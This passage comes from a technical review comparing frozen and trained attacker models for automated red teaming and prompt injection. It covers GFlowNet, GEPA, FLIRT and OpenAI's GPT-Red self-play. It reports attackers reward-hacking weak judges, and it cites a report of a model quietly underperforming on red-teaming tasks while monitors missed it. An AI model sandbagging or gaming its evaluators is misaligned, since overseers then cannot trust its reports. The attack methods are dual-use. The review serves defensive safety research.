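where $R(x)$ combines the judge's score with how natural the prompt is under the starting model, and training also learns the constant $Z$. The loss is zero for every prompt only if the attacker writes each one with probability $R(x)/Z$, so two prompts with equal rewards must be equally likely. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) takes the same approach.

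According to *Active Attacks*, a loss of this form aims for the same distribution $p^*$ as reward training with a penalty. Its practical advantage is that the attacker can train on any stored prompt, including a rare success it no longer generates, while standard policy-gradient methods need fresh samples from the current attacker.

The GFlowNet alone still did worse on Gemma than prompting with five examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes against safety-trained models are too rare to guide its training well, and they found it very sensitive to the settings that balance reward against naturalness. The supervised second stage was much less sensitive to these settings because it treats all prompts above the threshold the same.

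The second stage was also cheap. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, Lee and colleagues report these training times:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 hours |
| Reward plus a bonus for novelty | 4 days 7 hours |
| GFlowNet | 1 day 18 hours |
| Supervised second stage | 2 hours |

A developer can adapt the attacker to a new target by scoring the stored prompts against that target and repeating only the second stage. This worked clearly better on the new targets than using the old attacker unchanged. Prompting needs no training, but the prompted attacker in this experiment was far less successful.

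*Active Attacks* adds another remedy by changing the target during training. After each round, the researchers fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts found so far, so those prompts stop earning rewards. They also reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its memory. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on the prompts from every round. In one comparison, this attacker succeeded in six of the judge's 11 categories of harm, whereas the examples from each of the other reward-trained attackers fell into one. Fine-tuning the target added 78 minutes to the 22.5 hours of attacker training.

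Tava's target also kept learning, but this only delayed the loss of variety in the attacker's prompts. The reset in *Active Attacks* may explain the different result, since Tava's attacker kept what it had learned in earlier rounds. *Active Attacks* also pools the prompts from all rounds, so variety lost within one round does not limit the final collection.

### Measuring an attacker by the defence it produces

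*Active Attacks* ranks attackers mainly by how well a target resists attacks after training on each attacker's prompts, rather than by the attackers' success rates. The six attackers are based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and attack four targets with up to 7 billion parameters. Each attacker supplies 1,024 prompts, and the target learns to refuse them. The researchers then test the target on prompts from all six attackers. The defence rate is the share of these test prompts that, according to the judge, fail to produce a harmful answer.

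The second column of the table below gives the published averages. The third gives those averages recalculated without the prompts from the two copying attackers. For the last column, the researchers trained nine other models on prompts found against one small Qwen model.

| Source of the safety-training prompts | Against all six attackers | Against the four reward-trained attackers | Nine other models, all attackers |
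|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% | 10.3% | – |
| Five examples in the prompt | 52.3% | 28.9% | 75.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.8% | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Reward plus a bonus for novelty | 82.9% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised | 91.0% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| The same, with a changing target | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The defence rate is an indirect measure of an attacker, because it depends on what the target learns from the prompts. It also understates the differences between methods, because the targets already resisted about 98% of the prompts from each of the two copying attackers before any safety training. Those two attackers add 33 points to the average of every target, including the untrained ones. Without them, the difference between prompting and REINFORCE grows from 29 to 44 points.

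Other features of the measure favour the reward-trained attackers. Part of each score comes from testing a target on prompts from the attacker that supplied its training data, and almost every target does well on that part. A target that refused every request would score 100%. The researchers checked that safety training had little effect on scores on six benchmarks of general ability, but those benchmarks do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

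Developers, though, look for failures in order to fix them, so the defence rate is close to what matters to them. The last column therefore suggests a risk in training an attacker for reward without diversity. On the nine other models, prompts from REINFORCE gave slightly less protection than prompts from an attacker that was only given five examples. Only the attacker trained against a changing target did clearly better. Lee and colleagues' transfer results show the same pattern, with REINFORCE behind prompting on average and the more diverse attacker well ahead of both.

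### How far the result holds

The copying attackers in Lee and colleagues' experiment and in *Active Attacks* had poor examples. These came from public collections, which consist largely of harmful requests that safety-trained models have learned to refuse, and nobody had selected them for the target. Copying came closer to reward training in the two experiments that selected examples by their scores against the target. In the GPT-2 replication, the best supervised attacker reached 42%, compared with 69% after reinforcement learning.

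The attackers also received unequal feedback. In *Active Attacks*, the reward-trained attackers all had the same number of scored attempts, but the copying attackers had none. Lee and colleagues' published settings imply about 320,000 new prompts during GFlowNet training, each with five answers from the target, or roughly 1.6 million answers for the judge to score. The prompted attacker learned from none of them. This feedback may therefore explain much of the 67-point difference between the GFlowNet and prompted attackers on Gemma.

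Some of the reward-trained attackers' success may also have come from exploiting the judge. When Lee and colleagues trained with a weaker judge, the attacker learned to write prompts that the target refused but the judge still scored as harmful, in one case at 0.96 out of 1. A stronger judge gave the same exchange 0.02. For the Gemma results, they used the stronger judge in both training and testing, so the tests would not reveal that judge's errors. *Active Attacks* lists as a success an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which was answered accurately but which the judge flagged as specialised advice.

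Judge errors matter most when true failures are rare. If the judge in the Gopher experiment wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable replies, the 3.7% baseline would be mostly mistakes, and the supervised attacker would have trained mostly on false successes.

The attackers were also weak by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and neither it nor Gopher had been trained to follow instructions, so both were probably poor at using examples in a prompt. *Active Attacks* used a newer but still small model. Better models succeed more often before reward training, so there is less for the training to add. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an 8-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 20.9% of attempts at unfamiliar goals before training and 37.8% after it, and its successes were slightly more diverse before training. Training less than doubled the success rate there, whereas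 REINFORCE scored more than five times as high as prompting on Gemma, although the two tests were different.

None of these experiments gave a frozen attacker its own failed attempts, their scores or an explanation of what went wrong. The prompted attackers saw only a short list of earlier prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how much a frozen model could learn from the feedback used in reward training.

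## Learning from feedback written into the prompt

A frozen model can learn from its failures if its prompt contains earlier attempts, their scores and an explanation of what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds an optimiser on this idea and compares it with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

### How a reflective optimiser works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) searches for a better instruction. It starts with a simple one and repeats five steps until it has used up a fixed number of rollouts, which are complete attempts from input to score:

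1. Choose an instruction from the pool of candidates and run the model with it on three training examples.
2. Record what the model did on each example, its score and any written feedback. In a search task, for instance, the feedback lists the documents that the model failed to find.
3. Show these records and the current instruction to a language model, and ask it for a revised instruction.
4. Run the model with the revised instruction on the same three examples, and discard the revision if the average score does not rise.
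5. Test a surviving revision on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

The final result is the instruction with the highest average validation score. Step 4 is only a rough filter. If a model answers correctly half the time, a revision that changes nothing will still score higher on three examples about 34% of the time by chance.

The word "Pareto" refers to how GEPA chooses which instruction to revise. Suppose instruction A solves validation questions 1 and 2, B solves only question 3, and C solves only question 1. A has the best average, so a greedy search would always revise A and never build on whatever makes B work on question 3. GEPA keeps every instruction that is best or tied for best on at least one question, unless another is at least as good on all questions and better on at least one. This rule keeps A and B and drops C. GEPA then chooses between A and B in proportion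 to the number of questions on which each is best, so it picks A two thirds of the time. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the instruction with the best average.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B on six tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require several documents, IFBench tests whether a model obeys exact constraints on its output, and HoVer requires finding the evidence for a claim. In PUPA, the model gets help from an outside model without revealing private information. The other two tasks are sets of maths problems. The other method was GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, as in Tava's experiments. It had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

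| Task | Starting instruction | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best instruction after 678 rollouts. Its whole run there used 3,593, about a seventh of GRPO's budget. GEPA used most of its rollouts to validate candidates rather than to produce feedback.

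The comparison was unequal because GEPA read written feedback and GRPO received only scores. The reinforcement learning also looks weak, since it gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. According to the published settings, GRPO accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update, which would mean only 25 weight updates in 500 steps. However, the researchers tried several settings by hand, and full fine-tuning left a similar gap on a version of HoVer. GRPO's six-point lead on AIME is uncertain because the test has only 30 questions.

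Later work suggests that GEPA's advantage is more in speed than in the final result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran both methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three environments with deliberately flawed scoring. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model, but they report that it performed better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses two further comparisons. In one, by Chang and Chen, a simpler prompt search was competitive, but GRPO did better on some tasks. In the other, by Liu and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in a scoring rule. This last result may be the most relevant to attackers, because finding loopholes is arguably closer to red teaming than answering questions is.

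### Why words can carry more than a score

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed, and about 0.08 bits when 1% do. A thousand attempts at a 1% success rate therefore yield at most 81 bits. By comparison, a note that correctly names which of eight equally likely requirements the model missed carries 3 bits after a single attempt.

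A score also doesn't show which part of an attempt mattered. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, whereas written feedback can point to the sentence that caused the failure.

However, if the reflecting model receives only a prompt and a failure flag, its explanation of the failure is a guess. Any extra information has to come from the evaluator, which may report which requirements failed, or from the target's answer, which reinforcement learning usually reduces to a score.

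Written feedback can also be used to train a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model first receives feedback on an attempt, which changes its predictions for that attempt. It is then trained to make the improved predictions without the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model to give its corrected second answer on the first try. GEPA's lead over GRPO may therefore come as much from the richer feedback as from keeping the lessons in a prompt.

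One advantage of prompts is that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll used an automatic monitor to look for signs that a model was exploiting the flawed scoring. Among models that often did so, the monitor found the exploit more reliably in GEPA's instructions than in the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Deleting the passages about the exploit from the instructions reduced the behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the optimiser to look for exploits in most GEPA runs, but a supplementary analysis suggests that the advantage holds without this request. Reading the prompt might likewise make it easier to catch an attacker that has learned to fool its judge.

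### Wrong diagnoses and limited room

A plausible written diagnosis of a prompt's faults can still lead to a worse prompt. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (Koh, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised the instructions that GPT-4.1 mini used on HotpotQA. The first revision told GPT-4.1 mini to return only the exact short answer. It raised accuracy on 500 test questions from 51.4% to 60.4%, fixing 54 answers and breaking 9. The second revision was meant to correct answers that left out necessary qualifiers. It fixed 7 answers and broke 36 on the 500 validation questions, and the optimiser rejected it only because of this test.

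The first revision mainly changed the form of the answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a similar gain on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% in a single optimisation run. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer in a specified format, which turned near misses into exact matches. A short instruction can fix faults like these, but it is less clear that one can give a model a skill it lacks.

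Longer instructions can hold more lessons, but the lessons may be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of a Terminal-Bench 2.0 agent in two phases with different tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. The added text consisted of named lessons about individual tasks, and the lessons from the first set of tasks hurt performance on the second.

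### When prompt optimisation finds nothing to follow

A search can only improve an instruction if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show when this fails. Take $N$ candidate instructions for one question, and let $p_n$ be the true success rate with instruction $n$. If the model answers $M$ times with each instruction, the expected variance of the measured success rates is

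$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}[\,p_n(1-p_n)\,]}{M} \;+\; \operatorname{Var}[\,p_n\,],$$

where the mean and the variance run over the $N$ instructions. The first term is luck in the model's answers, and the second is real difference between the instructions. Prompt optimisation works when the second term is large enough to stand out.

Suppose two instructions have true success rates of 50% and 54%. With 30 answers for each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so the better instruction often looks worse. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 1,250 answers for each instruction.

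Gao and colleagues found large differences in performance between instructions on IFBench and small ones on AIME. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, while the AIME 2025 score barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.9%. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes instructions for a frozen one, and the scores were similar, at 39.5% on IFBench and 47.2% on AIME.

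Adding more training questions made the problem on AIME worse. Different questions favoured different instructions, so averaging over them cancelled out the differences between the instructions' scores. The p1 method keeps only the few questions on which the candidate instructions' scores differ most. Training the instruction writer on two such questions raised the AIME score to 54.0%, and another pair gave 50.1%. Training on one question led to overfitting. On IFBench, where a good instruction tends to help with most questions, using fewer questions lowered the score. GEPA's instruction for AIME contained details of particular training problems, while p1's gave general advice on reasoning.

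Red teaming a robust target may look more like AIME. If a frozen attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one instruction and 2% with another, measuring the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes roughly 1,200 attempts with each. Different target behaviours may also require different instructions, in which case averaging over all behaviours would hide the useful ones.

### What the reflecting model should see

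*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing the evidence and testing the revisions. On five datasets, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model both did the tasks and revised the instructions. Showing it only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of that came from one maths dataset, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the same approach lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A balanced mix of successes and failures gained 7.5 points on average, and no approach was best on every dataset.

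Much of the benefit of a reflective optimiser may come from discarding bad revisions rather than from understanding failures. The average gain was 4.5 points when the model revised instructions without seeing any examples but the search then tested the revisions on some. The gain was 3.6 points when the model read a random selection of attempts, and 1.4 when it revised with neither examples nor the extra testing. Each combination of approach and dataset had a single optimisation run, so small differences may be chance.

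Koh and colleagues found a clearer benefit from showing successes. Their best method gave the reflecting model failures along with successes on similar questions, and gained 9.0 points. With failures alone, the gain was 3.2 points, and the revision broke 19 correct answers instead of 9. The successes presumably show the reflecting model what a revision has to preserve.

Scores on the examples used to choose an instruction can overstate how well it works on new ones. Zhou and Cheng's nine approaches raised IFBench scores by an average of 10.7 points on the examples used to choose the instruction, but by only 2.9 points on new examples. A developer who optimises an attacker's instruction should therefore measure its success on behaviours not used in the search.

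### Frozen attackers that learn from scores

In a small demonstration, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at maths problems. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, though most of the failures were errors in answer format. They did not compare GEPA with a trained attacker, so the demonstration does not show whether its advantage over reinforcement learning extends to adversarial prompts. Lowering a maths score is also a different task from making a safety-trained model do something it should refuse.

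An older method, *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), applied the feedback loop directly to red teaming. It gave a frozen attacker, the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, a few example prompts written by people. In each of 1,000 rounds, the attacker wrote a new prompt, and automatic classifiers checked the target's output. Depending on the replacement rule, a successful prompt could then replace one of the examples. The main targets were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The baseline was the prompting method of Perez and colleagues, which picks examples from a single initial pool.

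| How the examples change | Success, standard version | Distinct prompts | Success, most protected version | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from one initial pool | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |
| New success replaces the latest one | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| New success replaces the oldest example | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Higher-scoring success replaces the weakest example | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |

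Repeated feedback helped, even when the researchers flipped 20% of the classifiers' labels. In that test, the score-based rule succeeded 77.6% of the time and the baseline 40.5%. When the target was a text model, the score-based rule succeeded 50.9% of the time and the baseline 9.9%.

Selecting examples by score can also cause mode collapse, making the attacker's prompts less varied even without fine-tuning. Against a version of Stable Diffusion with medium protection, the score-based rule reached 90.8% success, but only 30.8% of the prompts were distinct. Adding a diversity term to the rule made the prompts somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate.

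FLIRT is now mainly of historical interest. Its attacker was small and had no training in following instructions, and the target in its text experiments was GPT-Neo, which had no safety training. The main comparisons did not include a fine-tuned attacker. The loop also used only successes, so the attacker's prompt never included a failure.

A more recent method keeps the attacker model fixed and learns which instructions to give it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) builds each instruction from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million combinations. Before each attempt, a small neural network with 2,201 weights rates 500 random combinations. The attacker, Mixtral-8x7B, receives the highest-rated one and writes a prompt. The judge's verdict on the target's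 answer then updates the network.

The network has to balance reusing combinations that work against trying new ones. For each combination it estimates an expected score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, then draws a rating from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$. A combination with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ outranks one with $\mu = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ about 31% of the time, so the network still tries uncertain combinations. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious version that explores more and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts per target.

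| Target | Random combinations | Cautious network | Aggressive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The cautious network's successful prompts were about as varied as those from random combinations, while the aggressive network's were less varied. Training also partly transferred to a new target. An aggressive network trained against Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further training, well above random choice but below the 45.0% reached by training against Llama-3-70B directly.

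On HarmBench, the aggressive method succeeded on 93.4% of behaviours with Llama-3-70B as the target, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. However, it had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. If attempts were independent, a 1.8% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 93%.

These results show that a frozen attacker can improve considerably from pass-or-fail scores, without written feedback. The network's task is easier than a full attacker's, because it chooses among existing ingredients and can apply what it learns about one to others with similar meanings. Zymet and colleagues did not test an attacker fine-tuned on the same 10,000 scores, so the difference between the two approaches is unknown. Their network also cannot add a tactic that the collection lacks, while a frozen frontier model that refines its attempts from query to query could in principle devise one.

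## Frozen and trained attackers built on capable models

A frontier model can read a target's response to one attempt before writing the next, which most of the frozen attackers described so far could not do. This might narrow or even close the gap between frozen and trained attackers. GPT-Red provides the best test, because Wallace and colleagues trained it from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and compared it with frozen GPT-5.5 given the same tools.

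Most of their tests concern prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source is written to make a model follow instructions that neither its user nor its developer gave. The target is usually an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account.

### Successive and independent queries

Wallace and colleagues measured how much a frozen attacker gains from reading the target's responses. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without the usual training to refuse. In one condition, it wrote every prompt independently. In the other, it had the same number of queries to the target but read the result of each prompt before writing the next. The results included the target's response and could also include feedback from judges.

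For the same number of queries, successive attempts succeeded on more test cases than independent ones, especially when the attacker had many queries. Let $p_j$ be the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j).$$

If each of 20 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise its chance by one percentage point, the last attempt has a 21% chance and the overall chance rises to 92%. Independent attempts also never succeed on a test case that the attacker's usual approach cannot solve.

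This improvement comes from in-context learning alone. In a comparison where only the trained attacker can query the target, it would look like a benefit of training.

### GPT-Red against GPT-5.5

The main comparison used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people tried to mislead agents through prompt injection. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written prompts, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones to attack GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

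With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. When they announced GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues reported that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. If GPT-5.5's single attempts also succeeded in roughly 13% of scenarios, GPT-Red's lead over them was about 71 points, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with access to the target was smaller.

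GPT-Red tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often at the same number of queries. It did better than the human testers too, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of failure that GPT-Red would miss.

A second test used ten new tasks in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak private data. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Each attacker worked through all ten tasks one at a time, chose which to try next, and could use what it learned from one attempt in later ones. This gave the frozen model a good opportunity to learn in context. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and compared its number of successes with the number of tokens it had used.

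GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The size of the final difference is uncertain because there were only ten tasks and three runs. But further attempts seem to have helped GPT-5.5 little, which suggests that a developer could not have closed the gap just by paying for more tokens.

One likely reason is that the harder tasks needed strategies that GPT-5.5 rarely generates. During training, simple strategies appeared early, and some of the more complex and effective ones appeared only later. A frozen model can refine a strategy over many queries, but it must first generate one worth refining.

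### What GPT-Red had that GPT-5.5 lacked

The two attackers had the same starting weights and tools, but GPT-Red's training did much more than store the same information in a different way. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. The comparison by tokens counts only those each attacker used during the test, so it leaves out the training compute.

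GPT-Red also had far more training against models like the targets. It trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The test scenarios were new, but the targets, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, belong to the same family as those models. GPT-Red could therefore use what it had already learned about how such models fail, while GPT-5.5 had to learn this during the test.

The comparison therefore does not meet the equal-feedback condition. A closer test would give frozen GPT-5.5 either a written summary of what worked in GPT-Red's training or an instruction that an optimiser such as GEPA had improved on the same scenarios. It would show how much of the gap comes from that information and how much from changing the weights.

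Models may also differ in how willing they are to generate attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, underperformed on safety research tasks without making it obvious, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If GPT-5.5 behaved similarly, its results understate its ability. GPT-5.5 made normal progress on the easy tasks, which is some evidence against this, but a model could hold back only on tasks that seem more serious.

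### Training against targets that also learn

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time. In each round, the target gets a task, and the attacker gets a goal and a place where it may insert text. The attacker tries out prompts on the target and then submits one. If the submission breaks the rules of the scenario, the attacker earns nothing. Otherwise, the target continues its task with the submitted text in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task, so refusing everything is not a good strategy.

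Self-play can keep the difficulty in a range where the attacker learns. When training compares attempts within groups of $K$, as in Tava's experiments, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure, and so carries any signal, is

$$1-(1-p)^K-p^K$$

when each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. For $K = 16$, this is almost 100% at $p = 50\%$ but only 1.6% at $p = 99.9\%$. An attacker that nearly always succeeds against a frozen target thus has almost nothing left to learn from it. In Wallace and colleagues' runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the target learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones.

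Later versions of the attacker were generally better against every version of the target, so they had not simply adapted to the newest one. Attackers trained against a fixed target improved mainly against that target, did worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse.

Even in self-play, attackers trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against several targets reduced this problem, especially when the targets were robust to different kinds of adversarial prompt. For example, suppose there are three strategies and three targets, and each strategy succeeds 90% of the time on a different target and 10% on the other two. With one target, an attacker can succeed 90% of the time by always using the same strategy. With all three, that approach succeeds only 37% of the time on average, while an attacker that works out which target it faces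 can still reach 90%. The attacker therefore earns more reward by varying its strategy. This would not be true if one strategy worked equally well on all the targets, so adding more models of the same kind may not help.

### Which attacker produces the more robust target

Wallace and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-5 series model separately against three attackers: a frozen model that wrote prompts without querying the target, a frozen model that could query it, and a model that learned through self-play. They tested each resulting target on separate prompt injection benchmarks. The target trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

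A frozen attacker that queries the target can adapt to it within each task, but it starts every task favoring the same strategies. As the target learns to resist those strategies, the frozen attacker presumably finds fewer new failures for the target to learn from, while a trained attacker can keep finding them.

However, retraining a target on a more successful attacker's prompts does not always protect it better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that the PIPETTE researchers compared two reward-trained attackers. One succeeded on 68.75% of 560 tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B, and the other on 33.39%. The researchers retrained the target separately on each attacker's successful prompts, then tested both versions with three methods they had not seen. At worst, the version trained on the more successful attacker's prompts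 failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version.

The test was small, but in two of the three other set-ups, the attacker that succeeded more often also produced the weaker target. The researchers attribute this at least partly to attackers repeating a few techniques. The advantage of self-play in OpenAI's experiment may therefore depend as much on the variety of the attacker's prompts as on how often they succeed.

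OpenAI later used GPT-Red's prompts to train GPT-5.6, which resisted prompt injection better than earlier models in every evaluation. On categories of prompts and scenarios absent from its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results show that the attacker was useful, but they do not measure how much the choice of attacker mattered, because GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in other ways. The smaller experiment isolates that choice better.

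### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives exact figures for a much smaller attacker, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. The paper mainly tests whether training on some adversarial goals helps with others. Each instruction to the attacker described a goal in ordinary language and added either a specific example of it or a general approach to try. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote these additions, so the untrained attacker had much more guidance than Gopher, which was given a one-line instruction.

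The NVIDIA researchers trained the attacker with reinforcement learning on 36,220 such instructions. A language model judged success using a rubric written for each goal. For the new goals, the researchers measured success with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding failures in language models. These detectors are mostly simple programs, and the researchers did not use them in training.

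| Goals | Before training | After training, version chosen on validation data | Best result among trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.89% | 85% | 85% |
| New | 20.87% | 29.35% | 37.8% |

Training added 51 points on familiar goals but only 8 to 17 on new ones. The lower figure is probably closer to what a developer would get, because it comes from the version that did best on the validation data. Without a way to measure success on new goals, a developer would not know to choose the version that reached 37.8%.

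Some of the difference between familiar and new goals comes from overfitting. Success on the familiar goals was highest after three passes over the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier. The change of judge may also contribute. The rubrics for the familiar goals came from the same process as the rubrics used for the training reward, which could favour the trained attacker. The garak detectors can miss successes that take an unexpected form and can count some refusals as successes.

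Errors in the instructions also reduced the measured gain on new goals. In some cases, the process that wrote the instructions had changed the goal, so both attackers pursued something the detector did not check and scored zero. If this affected a quarter of the goals, the gains on the rest would be 11 and 23 points instead of 8 and 17, still far below 51.

Training slightly reduced the average diversity of the successful prompts, but the more successful trained versions tended to produce more diverse prompts. This differs from Tava's experiments, which showed a sharp trade-off between success and diversity. The instructions suggested many instances and approaches, and the attacker often followed these suggestions, which probably kept its prompts varied.

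The wide range of instructions and rubrics may also have limited reward hacking. The researchers found few significant examples of it, whereas in earlier experiments, attackers each trained on a single goal with a garak detector as the reward wrote simpler prompts and exploited the detector more often.

Training added 51 points over detailed instructions alone. The difference would probably have been smaller if the frozen attacker could also have learned from its earlier attempts.

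### Where the gap is widest

The ten-task test suggests that the gap grows with difficulty, at least up to a point. Repeated attempts explain some of this growth. The table shows a made-up case in which each attacker has 20 independent attempts at each task.

| Task | Frozen, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Frozen, 20 attempts | Trained, 20 attempts | Gap after 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
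| Easy | 10% | 30% | 88% | 99.9% | 12 points |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 64% | 55 points |
| Nearly impossible | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 2 points |

On the easy task, the trained attacker is three times as likely to succeed with one attempt, but most of the difference disappears with repeated attempts. On the hard task, 20 attempts are enough for the trained attacker but not for the frozen one. A developer who compares the two only on weak targets could therefore conclude that training is unnecessary, then find that it is needed when the targets improve.

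In the NVIDIA results, training helped less with the new goals than with the familiar ones, even though the new goals were harder for the untrained model. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain how much training helped. A trained attacker seems to have the largest advantage on hard tasks that resemble its training.

GPT-Red kept a large lead in new scenarios, but these were less of a departure from training than NVIDIA's new goals. They still involved prompt injection, the main subject of GPT-Red's training, and OpenAI had trained it on a very broad set of tasks and targets. NVIDIA chose new goals that safety datasets rarely cover, so its attacker had to cause different kinds of failure. It is unclear how much of its lead GPT-Red would keep after a similar change.

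There is less evidence on whether the gap shrinks as the starting model becomes stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers of two sizes to hold conversations with the target, and compared them with the same models before training. The trained and untrained models had the same instructions, and both could adapt to the target's replies. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, training raised the success rate by 62.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 30.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gap halved, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a stronger starting model has less room to improve on a fixed benchmark. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than either model, and training still helped it on the harder tasks.

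Training on a reward also stops working when the target is extremely hard to attack, because an attacker that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that small attackers trained directly against two versions of GPT-5.6 stayed at 0% success, but improved when first trained against suitably chosen easier targets.

OpenAI may face the same difficulty with GPT-Red's successors. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the conversation itself rather than in material an agent retrieves. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

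## Using prompting and training together

Prompting and training are often stages of one process, because an attacker that never succeeds cannot learn from a reward, and a better prompt may produce its first successes. A prompted model writes candidate attacks, and the judge selects those that work. Supervised fine-tuning on these makes the successful style the attacker's default, and reinforcement learning then searches for attacks that the earlier stages missed.

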